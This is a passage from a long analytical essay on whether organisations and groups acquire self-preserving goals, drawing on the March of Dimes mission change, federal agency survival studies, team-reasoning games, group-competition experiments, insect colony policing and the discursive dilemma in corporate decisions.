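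Philip Selznick, who had studied under Merton, explained how that could happen. In a 1943 article, he argued that running any organisation creates daily problems of its own, such as keeping the staff together and the funders content, and that the people who deal with these problems gradually let the solutions reshape the organisation's goals. He gave an example in his 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and planned the development of a poor region. The authority needed local support to survive, so it gave influential farming interests a share in its decisions, and they bent its agricultural policy in their favour.

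In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), Selznick added another cause, which had little to do with money or outside pressure. People can come to value an organisation "beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand". Someone who joins merely to get a job done sees it as a tool that a better one may replace. But members who have spent years there may find their friends and much of their identity in it, and will feel its end as a loss even if somebody else takes over the work. Selznick thought that an organisation valued for itself was often better at upholding its standards, and he did not regard such attachment as corruption. But these members may also go on protecting the organisation when it has nothing left to do.

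### The polio foundation looks for a cause

The standard example of an organisation with nothing left to do is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity whose story resembles that of the imaginary relief charity. President Franklin Roosevelt, whose paralysis was attributed to polio, founded it in January 1938 with his former law partner, Basil O'Connor. It paid for polio research and patient care. Most of its money came from small gifts that volunteers in more than 3,100 county chapters collected in a campaign called the March of Dimes.

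Dron (2025), in *Defining preventable birth defects*, used the charity's archives to trace what it did when it began to succeed. In 1953, as news of promising vaccines leaked out, O'Connor asked Melvin Glasser, a staff member, to consider a change of course. The leaders also hired a research bureau at Columbia University and the founders of the Gallup poll to find out what the public and the volunteers thought of the charity. These studies ran until 1956. Gifts were already falling by 1954, before anyone knew the final results of the vaccine trial.

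The foundation considered an odd collection of causes, including geriatrics, mental health, arthritis, the common cold, dental health and juvenile delinquency. According to an interview in the oral history collection of Columbia University Libraries (2006), O'Connor announced on 12 April 1955 that the vaccine worked and, when asked what would come next, named mental health as the country's greatest problem and said that the foundation might turn to it. But in July 1958, at a televised press conference in the Waldorf-Astoria Hotel in New York, the foundation announced that it would take on birth defects and juvenile arthritis and continue its work on polio. It dropped "for Infantile Paralysis" from its name.

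Dron's account of the search suggests that the leaders fitted the cause to the organisation. They wanted a cause that would keep the volunteers and that affected every region and class, because the foundation depended on many small gifts. Glasser told O'Connor in 1954 that donors gave out of "fantasy hope". A new cause needed only a slight promise that research would one day reduce the problem, "regardless of how far in the future". The staff also recorded a serious objection to birth defects. For years they would have to turn away most of the affected children, because medicine could do nothing for them. The foundation chose birth defects anyway. Dron remarks that these conditions proved even harder to eliminate than germs, which ensured that the programme would last.

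None of this proves that the foundation wanted to survive for its own sake. Its national network of volunteers, like the relief charity's staff and trucks, might have done more good if it was kept together. Mary Lasker, the medical campaigner interviewed in the oral history, had no job at the foundation to protect. She wanted it to take up mental health because it had "the right kind of an organization" for the work, and was sorry when it did not.

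A better test is whether the foundation would let somebody else do the work. Juvenile arthritis already had a charity, the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation, and critics in 1958 complained that the two would compete for the same donors. One journalist noted that the March of Dimes had refused to join the United Fund, a joint appeal for many charities, although it was building a similarly broad programme. Dron's list includes only new missions for the foundation, not the option of closing it. This looks more like a final self-regarding goal than instrumental self-preservation, though a leader who sincerely believed the foundation was better than its rivals would have done the same.

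Sociologists know the case mainly from *The Volunteers* (1957), by David Sills of the Columbia bureau. Tolbert and Hiatt credit the book with showing how the foundation redefined its goals after the vaccine. But the book drew on research that the foundation had commissioned while it was looking for a new purpose, and it appeared a year before the announcement, so Sills could observe the search but not its result.

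### Careers, loyalty and selection

Tolbert and Hiatt think case studies of such changes hint at a simple explanation, that leaders keep an organisation going for their own benefit. The polio foundation had full-time staff who would have lost their jobs if it had closed. But it also depended on thousands of unpaid volunteers, who can't have stayed for a salary. The kind of loyalty Selznick described better explains why they stayed.

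Careers and loyalty need different remedies. Fair severance terms might satisfy staff who care only about their pay, but would do little for a retired nurse who has run the relief charity's fundraising stall for twenty years. The nurse might accept a merger that kept the charity's name and local branches, even though it wouldn't help an accountant who lost their job.

Organisations can also look self-serving because of *selection*, even if none of them changes. Suppose founders set up a hundred charities, twenty of which will do anything to survive. In each decade, nine in ten of these last, but only half of the others do. After thirty years, about fifteen of the twenty remain, along with ten of the other eighty. The share that will do anything to survive has risen from a fifth to three-fifths, without any charity betraying its purpose or any official growing attached to a salary. Someone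 who saw only the survivors might conclude that charities become selfish as they age.

A feature can help an organisation survive without being a goal. A charity whose charter promises "to relieve sickness" will probably outlast one that promises to end a particular disease, whether or not anyone wants it to last, because there will always be sickness to relieve. Selection can therefore produce many durable organisations that have no ego, though it will also favour those that have one.

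The same bias affects the case studies. Sociologists looking for examples of goal displacement could use the polio foundation, which changed its mission, but not a charity that finished its work and closed. Measuring how common survival is requires a list of organisations from their founding, including those that later closed. The American federal government has kept something close to such a list.

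### How long government agencies last

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. Of the 175 on his earlier list, 27 (about 15 per cent) had gone. This seemed to confirm a common belief that nobody can abolish a government agency once it exists.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, counted differently and found that agencies were much less permanent. He used the government's official manual, which has an appendix of agencies that have ended, to study those created between 1946 and 1997. Of the 426 agencies, 251 were gone by the end of 1997. Lewis gives the share as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure that appears in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*,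 made a third count, following the agencies of Franklin Roosevelt's first term.

| Study | Agencies counted | Period | Number that ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 that existed in 1923 | 1923 to 1973 | 27 (15%) |
| Lewis | 426 new ones from 1946 onwards | 1946 to 1997 | 251 (59%) |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 new ones from 1933 to 1936 | until 2007 | 47 (75%) |

These percentages understate the gap between Kaufman's and Lewis's findings, because many of Lewis's agencies existed for only part of the period. In Kaufman's sample, roughly one agency in 300 ended each year. In Lewis's, which covered 6,550 agency-years, the rate works out at about one in 26.

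Much of the difference probably comes from the samples. Kaufman's list included only agencies that existed in 1923, so he started with agencies that had already got through their early years. He missed any agency that began in 1930 and ended in 1950. Agencies often end early; Boin and colleagues found that just over half of those they studied lasted no more than twelve years. Kaufman also looked only at executive departments, and many of his agencies did things that any state has to do. He admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

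Lewis also defined death broadly. He counted an agency as terminated if its name, place and functions all changed, even if its staff and some of its work carried on, but not if it was only renamed or moved intact to another department. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created a Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. Such a change is hardly evidence that government shrinks, but it matters more to the question of whether an organisation can protect its own identity, which the commission failed to do.

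The two studies are therefore compatible, but Lewis's is the better guide to how long a new agency is likely to last. He suggests that people overestimate the durability of old agencies because they remember the ones that still exist. Few people have heard of defunct agencies such as the Grain Futures Administration or the US Shipping Board. Federal agencies also don't seem unusually durable compared with other organisations. Glor (2013) compared published studies of private, non-profit and public organisations and found the highest average death rates in the American federal government.

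Lewis found that agencies were in most danger from their political opponents, with the risk of termination about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive order. Among the agencies from Roosevelt's first term, however, Boin and colleagues found that his own party, the Democrats, abolished 83 per cent of those that ended. This contradicts Lewis less than it seems to, since more than half of those agencies were gone before the Republicans next won either Congress or the presidency.

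Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested the economist Anthony Downs's 1967 claim that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. They found that among federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, the risk did not simply fall with age. They argue that politicians terminate an agency only after they have had time to learn about it. Even a steady fall would not have shown that agencies learn to defend themselves, because the weakest might just have died first.

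These figures are weak evidence of what any agency wanted. An agency that lobbied desperately and lost counts as a death, and one that nobody ever thought of closing counts as a survivor. But the figures show that organisations often don't last beyond their usefulness, whether or not they want to. Eight of the agencies that Boin and colleagues studied existed to provide relief during the Depression, and these lasted eight years on average, compared with 31 for the rest.

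## Whether unselfish members make an unselfish group: games, experiments and insect colonies, 1964 to 2025

Officials who need their salaries and volunteers who love their local branch both have reasons to keep an organisation going. A founder might hope to avoid this problem by recruiting people who want nothing for themselves, since perhaps the group would then want nothing for itself either. Niebuhr disagreed because he thought the self-sacrifice of patriots fed the egoism of nations, but real nations also contain citizens who simply want cheap land. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can separate the two kinds of member because the theorist stipulates exactly what each one wants.

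### Two nurses and two villages

Unselfish people can fail to act together even when they want the same thing. Suppose two nurses from the relief charity have lost radio contact in the hills. One carries the drug and the other the syringes, and each can reach only one of two villages before dark. The table shows how many patients they will treat.

| | Second nurse goes to the large village | Second nurse goes to the small village |
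|---|---|---|
| First nurse goes to the large village | 10 | 0 |
| First nurse goes to the small village | 0 | 4 |

Game theorists call this a Hi-Lo game. The answer looks obvious, and in experiments the overwhelming majority of people choose the better option, but Gold and Sugden (2007) point out in *Theories of Team Agency* that ordinary game theory cannot derive it. Under that theory, the first nurse should do whatever will treat the most patients, given what the second is likely to do. If *p* is the chance that the second nurse goes to the large village, the first can expect to treat 10*p* patients there and 4(1 − *p*) in the small one, so she should choose the large village whenever *p* is above 2/7. But to find *p*, she has to work out what the second nurse will do, and the second nurse is trying to work out the same thing about her. If each expected the other to go to the small village,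 each would be right to go there, and assuming that both are rational does not rule this out.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold developed a different account, called *team reasoning*. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", finds the combination of actions that best serves the team's objective, and does their part in it. The first nurse sees that the best combination is for both to go to the large village, so she goes there. She doesn't have to guess what her colleague is guessing. In Gold and Sugden's version, though, she must know that both of them think of themselves as one unit, that both want to treat as many patients as possible, and that one combination is better than all the others. Each must also know that the other knows this, and so on.

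Kinder preferences would not have the same effect. Gold and Sugden show this with the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their example, two cooperators get 8 each and two defectors get 6 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players become perfect altruists who care only about the average of the two payoffs. That average is 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if they choose differently, so they are now playing Hi-Lo. An altruist who expects the other to defect should also defect, because this raises the average from 5 to 6.

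The Finnish philosopher Raimo Tuomela drew a similar distinction between two ways of serving a group. In the *pro-group I-mode*, a person adopts the group's good as a personal goal and pursues it as an individual. In the *we-mode*, the members act for the group's reasons and have jointly committed to a goal that they can only achieve or miss as a group. A nurse in the I-mode wants to treat the patients just as much as a nurse in the we-mode does, but she still has to guess where her colleague will go. Petersson (2016), in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, lists Tuomela with Bacharach and Sugden among the theorists who blame such puzzles on the assumption that only individuals act.

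Reasoning as a team does not turn the nurses into a group agent because, like Pettit's human chain on the beach, they have a plan for one occasion and no procedure for making the next one. But a group whose members think in this way can preserve itself through their selflessness. *Collective Identity*, an essay written in connection with the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, describes a soldier who dies by falling on a grenade to save the troop. The soldier can be read as an altruist who values the lives of the others, or the troop can be read as caring about its own survival and sacrificing him to secure it, even though all the thinking happens in one brain.

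People don't always think as a team. When strangers play the prisoner's dilemma once, anonymously and for money, between 40 and 50 per cent typically cooperate. Bacharach compared the game to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. One player may see a problem for "us" while another sees a contest, and neither chooses how to see it. A player who sees "us" therefore has to allow for a partner who doesn't. Let *w* be the chance that a player thinks as a team. If team thinkers cooperate and others defect, Gold and Sugden's payoffs give an expected average of 8*w*² + 10*w*(1 − *w*) + 6(1 − *w*)². This exceeds 6, the average when both players defect, only if *w* is above one half, so even a committed team reasoner should defect among strangers who are less likely than that to think as a team.

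### Two charities bid for one drug

Suppose everyone thinks as a team, but there are two teams. The relief charity and another charity in the next valley both need a scarce drug. If both hold back and buy at the usual price, each can treat 300 patients. If only one bids for the whole shipment, it can treat 500 and the other can treat none. If both bid, the price rises so much that each can treat only 100. The table gives these numbers in hundreds, with the relief charity's patients first.

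| | Rival holds back | Rival bids |
|---|---|---|
| Relief charity holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Relief charity bids | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The staff of each charity care only about how many patients their own charity treats. If the rival holds back, bidding lets the relief charity treat 500 patients instead of 300. If the rival bids, bidding lets it treat 100 instead of none. The rival's staff reason the same way, so both charities bid and together treat 200 patients, when they could have treated 600 by both holding back.

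Nobody in either charity wants anything for themselves, and team reasoning doesn't change the outcome. Each employee asks "What should we do?", concludes that the charity should bid, and does their part. A little selfishness might have helped. Suppose a charity can afford to bid only if its staff give up a month's pay. Selfish employees would each leave this to the others, so neither charity could raise the money, and each charity would treat 300 patients. In 1994 the psychologist Gary Bornstein and a colleague tested a similar situation, in which participants could give up money to help their own team at the expense of another. They did so much more often than people who faced the same personal payoffs in a single group with no rival.

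The staff are unselfish but partial to their own patients. If they also counted the other charity's patients, they would hold back, because doing so raises the joint total from 500 to 600 if the rival holds back and from 200 to 500 if it bids. The case fits Rousseau's remark that a will can be general for a state's own members and particular towards everyone else.

Neither charity in this example has a final self-regarding goal, because each bids for the sake of its patients. But the same reasoning applies to any total the members want to increase. If the figures in the table were donations or staff numbers, the same devoted employees would be serving a charity whose goal was its own size. Removing self-interest from individuals can therefore just move it to the group. Selfless staff don't prevent this, because it depends on what the charity asks them to maximise.

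The game does not prove that groups have to behave like this. The two boards could meet, start to think of both charities as "us" and agree to hold back, much as many individuals cooperate in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Whether groups do this as often as individuals is an empirical question.

### Groups and individuals in the laboratory

Psychologists have had some people play such games alone against another person, and others play in a group against another group. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 of these comparisons and found that groups generally compete more than individuals, a difference called the *discontinuity effect*. The effect was larger when members decided as a group, when participants could communicate freely and when their interests clashed severely. It was smaller against an opponent programmed to reciprocate than against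 one programmed to cooperate. This suggests that greed is part of the cause, since a group has little to fear from an opponent that keeps cooperating.

Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, repeated the comparison with 398 students at the University of Southampton, in one of the largest experiments of this kind. Each student made one choice. Those in the group condition learned that they belonged to a group of about ten, which would decide by majority vote. Of these students, 74 per cent chose to compete, against 63 per cent of those who played as individuals. Where both sides had equal power over the outcome, the rates were 69 and 43 per cent, though the experiment was too small to establish that power affected the gap. Students in groups distrusted the other side more and cared more about winning.

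Wildschut and Insko list five possible causes. One is fear, because people trust a group less than they trust a person and defect to protect themselves. The other four are reasons people might be greedier in groups. Members may support one another in a selfish choice, or hide among the others so nobody can blame them. They may also feel pressure to favour their own side, or excuse their greed by telling themselves it helps their fellow members.

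Making members' choices public to their own group should restrain them if they compete because they can hide, but should make them more competitive if they compete because the group expects it. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, placed female students in separate cubicles and told half of them that they would meet the rest of their group afterwards to discuss their decisions.

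| Experiment | Competitive choices by group members | Competitive choices by individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Wildschut and Insko, all conditions | 74% | 63% |
| Wildschut and Insko, equal power | 69% | 43% |
| Wildschut and colleagues, 2015, choices discussed afterwards | 50% | 14% |
| Wildschut and colleagues, 2015, choices kept private | 26% | 17% |

Making choices public nearly doubled how competitive group members were but barely changed how individuals played. When choices were private, the difference between groups and individuals was not statistically significant. In this experiment, at least, people seem to have competed because they thought their own side wanted it. Wildschut and Insko also mention that people who are prone to guilt compete less than others when they play for themselves, but more when they play for a group and are reminded of its members' welfare. This is the closest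 laboratory match to the two charities, because concern for others makes people treat outsiders worse.

Most of these experiments compare individuals facing individuals with groups facing groups, so they change both who is playing and whom they face. Niebuhr's claim that groups behave worse than individuals concerns only who is playing. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* describes an experiment that separated the two changes. Pairs of individuals competed least and pairs of groups competed most. When a group met an individual, both sides fell in between and did not differ significantly from each other. So Niebuhr was at most half right, because some of the apparent bad behavior of groups is a reaction to facing another group.

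Economists have reached a similar result. Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, conclude that groups are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts. In the ultimatum game, one side proposes how to divide some money, and neither side gets anything if the other refuses. *Suggested further reading*, an annotated list that accompanies the article, describes an experiment with this game in which groups of three demanded about ten percentage points more for themselves than individuals did. In another experiment, groups of three who could give money to a powerless recipient gave almost 40 per cent less than individuals did.

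Some results on the list do not fit. An earlier experiment on giving found no difference between pairs and individuals, and the more generous member of a pair had more influence on what it gave. In a game where one side offers a wage and the other decides how hard to work, groups worked less than individuals when their members chatted by computer, but harder than individuals when they talked face to face. How members talk to each other can evidently matter as much as being in a group.

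Self-interest cannot explain everything groups do in these games either. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, groups were also more likely than individuals to harm their opponents in a "joy of destruction" game, in which players must pay to do harm and a purely self-interested player would destroy nothing. Neither different beliefs about the opponent, nor a wish to return bad treatment, nor a dislike of inequality explained the difference.

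### Teams that learned to cooperate

The clearest results in the other direction come from games that people play many times. *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Cooper and Kagel, 2023) compared 58 two-person teams with 104 individuals at Ohio State University. Each round had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another with the same opponent, so players could reward cooperation and punish defection. After each match, they faced a new opponent.

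Teams cooperated less than individuals at first, but more later. In the opening round of the first match, both sides cooperated in 10.3 per cent of the games between teams and 19.2 per cent of those between individuals. By the last match that Cooper and Kagel could compare, the figures were 55.2 and 36.5 per cent. The teams' recorded discussions suggest that they first defected mostly out of fear that the other team would. After long conversations, in which one member asked, "Is this a test of our selfishness? lol", many teams decided to cooperate for a few rounds and see whether the other side followed.

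Discussion seems to explain why teams played differently from individuals. When Cooper and Kagel gave players a silent partner who shared the winnings but had no say, the players behaved much like individuals. Discussion also made teams slower to change strategy, because when two teammates disagreed about whether to switch, they kept their existing strategy 87 per cent of the time. This helped teams keep cooperating once they had started, but they were worse than individuals at getting out of mutual defection.

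Kamei and Tabero (2022), in *The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices*, found another advantage of teams. Their participants could pay into a common fund and vote on fines for those who did not pay. Teams voted much more often than individuals for fines large enough to deter free riders.

Groups may be better than individuals at pursuing whatever payoff they have, which would explain many of these findings, though not the joy of destruction. This skill would lead them to defect in a single prisoner's dilemma but learn to cooperate in a long series. The relief charity's board would then be more likely than a lone director to bid for the drug in a single crisis, but also more likely to reach a truce with a rival it expected to meet every year.

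But the experiments reveal little about whether groups have goals of their own. The experimenters set the payoffs, and the groups last an hour or two, own nothing and have no future to protect. Some groups hardly exist, as in the 2025 experiment, where each student decided alone and nobody counted the votes that were supposed to settle the group's choice. The 26-point gap under equal power therefore measures what people do when they *believe* they are acting for a group. A better way to test for an ego would be to find teams that have worked together for months, offer the members more money if they disband, and see how many refuse. Even then, the members might refuse only because they like one another.

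### Why worker bees raise their sisters

Biologists now think that the bees or ants in a colony have conflicting interests, and that colonies are peaceful partly because the workers stop one another from cheating. Hobbes thought that bees and ants live in peace because the private good of each is the same as the common good.

In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton explained how natural selection can favour an animal that helps another, even if it has fewer offspring as a result. A gene that makes an animal help others can spread if the recipients are likely enough to carry the same gene. This condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of the two animals (how much more likely than average they are to share a gene), *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has because of the help, and *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up.

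The value of *r* between full sisters is one half in most animals. Suppose a bird gives up two chicks of her own to help her sister raise five more than the sister would have raised alone. Then *rb* is 2.5, which is more than 2, so selection favours helping. If the sister raises only three more, *rb* is 1.5 and selection favours birds that raise their own chicks instead.

A worker ant or bee usually gives up far more, because she may never have any offspring. In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of genes, so all of a father's daughters inherit the same genes from him. Hamilton noticed that if their mother mated once, *r* is three quarters between sisters, but only one half between a female and her own daughter. A female therefore seemed to do better by raising sisters than daughters, but her relatedness to a brother is only one quarter, so in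 a brood with equal numbers of each the average is one half, the same as for her own young.

Selection then favours whichever choice lets her raise more young. Suppose a young wasp who leaves home has a one-in-five chance of founding a nest that produces ten offspring, which gives her two on average. If she can add three siblings to her mother's brood by staying, selection favours staying. The argument works best where the mother mates with only one male, because more fathers make the siblings less closely related. In 2008 William Hughes and colleagues compared 267 species of ants, bees and wasps. They concluded that in all eight lineages where worker castes had evolved separately, the ancestral females mated with a single male.

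In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued that Hamilton's approach added nothing to ordinary natural selection and that relatedness did not cause the evolution of workers. More than a hundred biologists signed a reply. Both sides accept that workers give up their own reproduction, and that colonies that cooperate well can outcompete those that do not.

### Policing inside the colony

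Hamilton's reasoning explains why a worker might cheat as well as why she helps. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. A worker's relatedness to her own son is 0.5, but to a son of the queen it is only 0.25, so, other things being equal, selection favours a worker who lays her own eggs.

Selection also favours workers who stop other workers from laying eggs. A honeybee queen mates with many males. If she has mated with ten, about one in ten of a worker's nestmates is a full sister, and the rest are half-sisters. The worker's relatedness to a full sister's son is 0.375 and to a half-sister's son 0.125, so her average relatedness to a nephew is 0.15. She is more closely related to the queen's sons, at 0.25. A worker therefore passes on the most copies of her genes if she and the queen are the only ones laying eggs.

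The biologist Francis Ratnieks worked out this argument in 1988. The next year, he and Kirk Visscher reported that honeybee workers do eat eggs laid by other workers, while sparing most of the queen's. Only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. If the queen had mated only once, relatedness alone would give workers no reason to eat each other's eggs, because nephews would be closer kin than brothers. In a comparison of ten species published in 2006, Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks found that fewer workers tried to lay where nestmates destroyed workers' eggs more effectively, so much of the workers' apparent selflessness is a response to policing.

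The two charities harmed each other even though their members were selfless. Honeybee workers, by contrast, have conflicting reproductive interests, but they keep one another in check so thoroughly that the hive acts almost as one. A group can therefore be united without having unselfish members.

For this reason, some biologists call such a colony an organism. In a 2009 article, David Queller and Joan Strassmann proposed that an organism is a living thing whose parts cooperate a great deal and conflict very little. The parts don't have to be joined together. A human body fits this definition even though cancer cells sometimes multiply and harm it, and so does a honeybee colony, even though a few workers lay eggs. A paper wasp nest in which several females fight over who may breed fits less well. The definition covers only what happens inside the colony, so a colony can meet it while fighting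 every other colony within reach.

### In what sense a colony has an ego

Colonies do fight. Honeypot ants in the American deserts raid weaker neighbours, kill the queen and carry off the young to work in their own nest. Workers also die for the colony, like the soldier with the grenade, though probably without any thought of protecting it. In the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus*, a few workers stay outside each evening to hide the nest entrance with sand, and most do not survive the night.

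This is strong evidence of instrumental self-preservation, if a colony has goals, as Pettit thinks it does. But the resistance to dissolution that Wheeler saw in ant colonies need not be a final goal, and the life of a bumblebee colony suggests that it isn't. The colony starts in spring with a single queen. In late summer it switches from raising workers to raising males and new queens, and in autumn all the bees die except the young mated queens. The colony defends itself fiercely for as long as this helps it to reproduce, and then comes to an end.

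Honeybee colonies can live for many years, but their unity also depends on reproduction. If a colony loses its queen and cannot raise another, policing breaks down. The workers lay eggs, and the colony produces a last batch of males before it dies out. If the colony's main goal were to keep existing, its workers would presumably cooperate until the end.

It is difficult to infer what an animal or a colony wants from what evolution favoured. Natural selection also shaped human beings to reproduce, yet people, including those who never want children, want to live for the sake of living. The bumblebee colony might in principle also want to live, with other programming overriding that desire in autumn. However, its behaviour can be explained without such a desire, and a colony cannot tell anyone what it wants.

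A colony represents itself only in a limited sense. Ants recognise nestmates by smell and attack ants that smell wrong, so the colony distinguishes itself from others. Honeybee foragers who wait a long time to unload their nectar perform a dance that recruits more bees to receive it, so the hive also responds to information about its own state. But no bee needs an idea of the hive for this to work. A reader who commented on *Collective Identity* similarly doubted that ants have any model of the colony and suggested that they just carry out "their ant procedures".

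Evidence for a felt self is weaker still. Prospect's *What it’s like to be an ant* (2021) describes an experiment with the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which three notched circles make people see edges that are not there. When researchers laid out slices of melon in this pattern, ants walked in single file along the missing edges. But each ant might have been following local cues, and a system can be fooled without feeling anything. In 2019 other researchers proposed training a colony to increase or reduce its foraging as the light changed, then giving it an ambiguous signal to see whether its members reacted anxiously. An anxious reaction would not show whether the anxiety belonged to the ants, the colony or neither.

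A colony that starves has certainly failed at something, but whether it has group-level interests that starvation harms depends on what well-being is. Of the five kinds of ego, a colony clearly has only the instrumental kind, and perhaps a rudimentary form of self-representation, but this is enough to make it very dangerous to other colonies.

Among Argentine ants, a group can extend far beyond a single nest. Across much of coastal California, workers from nests hundreds of kilometres apart accept one another as nestmates, and biologists treat these nests as a single supercolony. Near San Diego it borders several smaller supercolonies of the same species, and where the supercolonies meet, their workers kill one another in large numbers.

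## How a group can hold goals its members do not, 1979 to 2019

An ant colony raids its neighbours without any ant deciding on the raid. It is harder to see how a company could intend something its members do not, because the people who make its plans know what they are planning. The American philosopher Peter French offered an explanation in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979).

### Whose intention is a company's?

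French imagined three Gulf Oil executives who must decide whether the company will join an international uranium cartel. Junior staff have sent them many reports, and they vote to join. Their private reasons may have nothing to do with the reports. One may hope for promotion, and another may just want to get home. French argued that Gulf Oil can still have a reason of its own, because it has an *internal decision structure*. This consists of a chart of offices, which fixes who may decide what, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's. In particular, the decision has to carry out established company policy. When the right people vote in the right way for something that fits the policy, the same event can truly be described both as three people voting yes for their own reasons and as Gulf Oil joining a cartel for the company's reasons.

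French argued that company policy is more than what the present directors want. In his account, founders with different aims have to merge them into a long-term view that none of them held alone, and this view then changes more slowly than the directors' own aims do. He also thought that a radical change of policy creates a new corporation. If taking up another disease is radical enough, the relief charity could not survive by doing so. Its staff, trucks and name would remain, but they would be parts of a different agent.

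In 1983 the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez replied that corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do. He argued that people are responsible for an act when they form the intention and carry it out with their own bodies. A company has no body, so its employees carry out all its acts, and the intention behind each act starts in the employee who performs it or in a colleague. French's decision structure gives us a rule for *calling* that intention the company's, but on Velasquez's view it does not give the company an intention. He also feared that people who believed in corporate persons would rank the corporation's good above that of its members, as some theorists of the state had done.

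The Gulf Oil case cannot settle this dispute, because all three executives intended the company to join. Their reasons differed from the company's, but their decision was the same. French's position would be stronger if a group could properly decide on something its members opposed.

### Three votes that do not add up

By 1986, the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had noticed that a court of several judges can reach different verdicts depending on what the judges vote on. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit 2003) describes a general version of this problem, the *discursive dilemma*, in which majority votes on connected questions can give inconsistent answers even though every voter is consistent.

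A smaller version of the relief charity can show how this happens. Suppose it has a board of three, and under its charter it must close if and only if it has met its goal of ending the disease and another body can take over the remaining work, such as caring for people the disease left disabled. The treasurer thinks both conditions hold. The nurse agrees that the disease has gone but does not trust anyone else with the patients. The doctor would trust the health ministry with them but suspects that the parasite survives in wild animals.

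| | We have met our goal | Another body can take over the rest | We should close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member has applied the charter correctly, but the majority's answers contradict it. The board can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two premises and accepting the conclusion that follows. The charity then closes, although two of the three board members want to keep it open. If the board instead votes only on the conclusion, the charity stays open, but it will struggle to explain why to a donor who has read the charter, since for each condition for closing, most of the board believes it holds.

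So if the board accepts what follows from its premises, the charity's judgment is less self-preserving than that of most of its members, which is the opposite of what the cynic expects.

Velasquez could still say that the intention to close started with the treasurer. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example in which no member supports the group's decision. The employees of a company they own must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can each bear the loss. If there are three employees and each rejects a different condition, every condition has a majority of two to one, but all three employees conclude that they should keep the pay rise. If the company goes by the majority view on each condition, it gives up the pay rise against the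 judgment of everyone in it.

The clash arises because a different majority supports each premise. It need not be common. If the charity's three members formed their views independently, and every combination of views on the two premises were equally likely, it would occur in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 per cent. But a group can't know in advance that it will avoid the clash.

### Why no voting rule avoids the problem

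List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, *P* and *Q*, together with "*P* and *Q*" and its negation. They assume that every member's judgments are *complete* (the member accepts each proposition or its negation), *consistent* (never both) and *deductively closed* (the member also accepts whatever follows from the propositions they accept). They ask whether any rule for combining these judgments can guarantee that the group's judgments have the same properties, while meeting three conditions.

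*Universal domain* requires the rule to work for every possible combination of rational opinions among the members. *Anonymity* requires the result not to depend on who holds which opinion, so it would stay the same if the nurse and the doctor swapped views. *Systematicity* requires the group's answer on a proposition to depend only on the members' answers to that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. If a majority is enough to settle whether the disease has gone, it must also be enough to settle whether to close.

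No rule meets all three conditions and always gives complete, consistent and deductively closed results. The charity's board shows why. Let *P* be "we have met our goal" and *Q* be "another body can take over the rest". Two of the three members accept *P*, two accept *Q*, and two accept that *P* and *Q* are not both true. Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat equally supported propositions alike, so it must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group rejects all three, it must, to be complete, accept that *P* is false and that *P* and *Q* are both true, which is also a contradiction.

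The same argument works for larger boards with an odd number of members. We can add members in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, and the three propositions will still have equal support. A board with an even number of members can split evenly on *P*. *P* and its negation then have equal support, so the group has to accept both or neither.

### What a group can give up

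Groups do act on reasonably consistent judgments, so they must be relaxing one of the requirements. List and Pettit discuss six ways to do this and think that four are workable. They call the other two, tolerating contradictions and refusing to draw conclusions, unattractive. The choice can determine whether the charity survives.

| What the group gives up | How it decides | What happens to the charity |
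|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Members first bring their views closer together | It depends on which views change |
| Anonymity | One person settles the matter | It closes only if that person thinks it should |
| Systematicity | Members vote on the premises and accept what follows | It closes |
| Completeness | The group accepts only what a very large majority supports | It reaches no decision |

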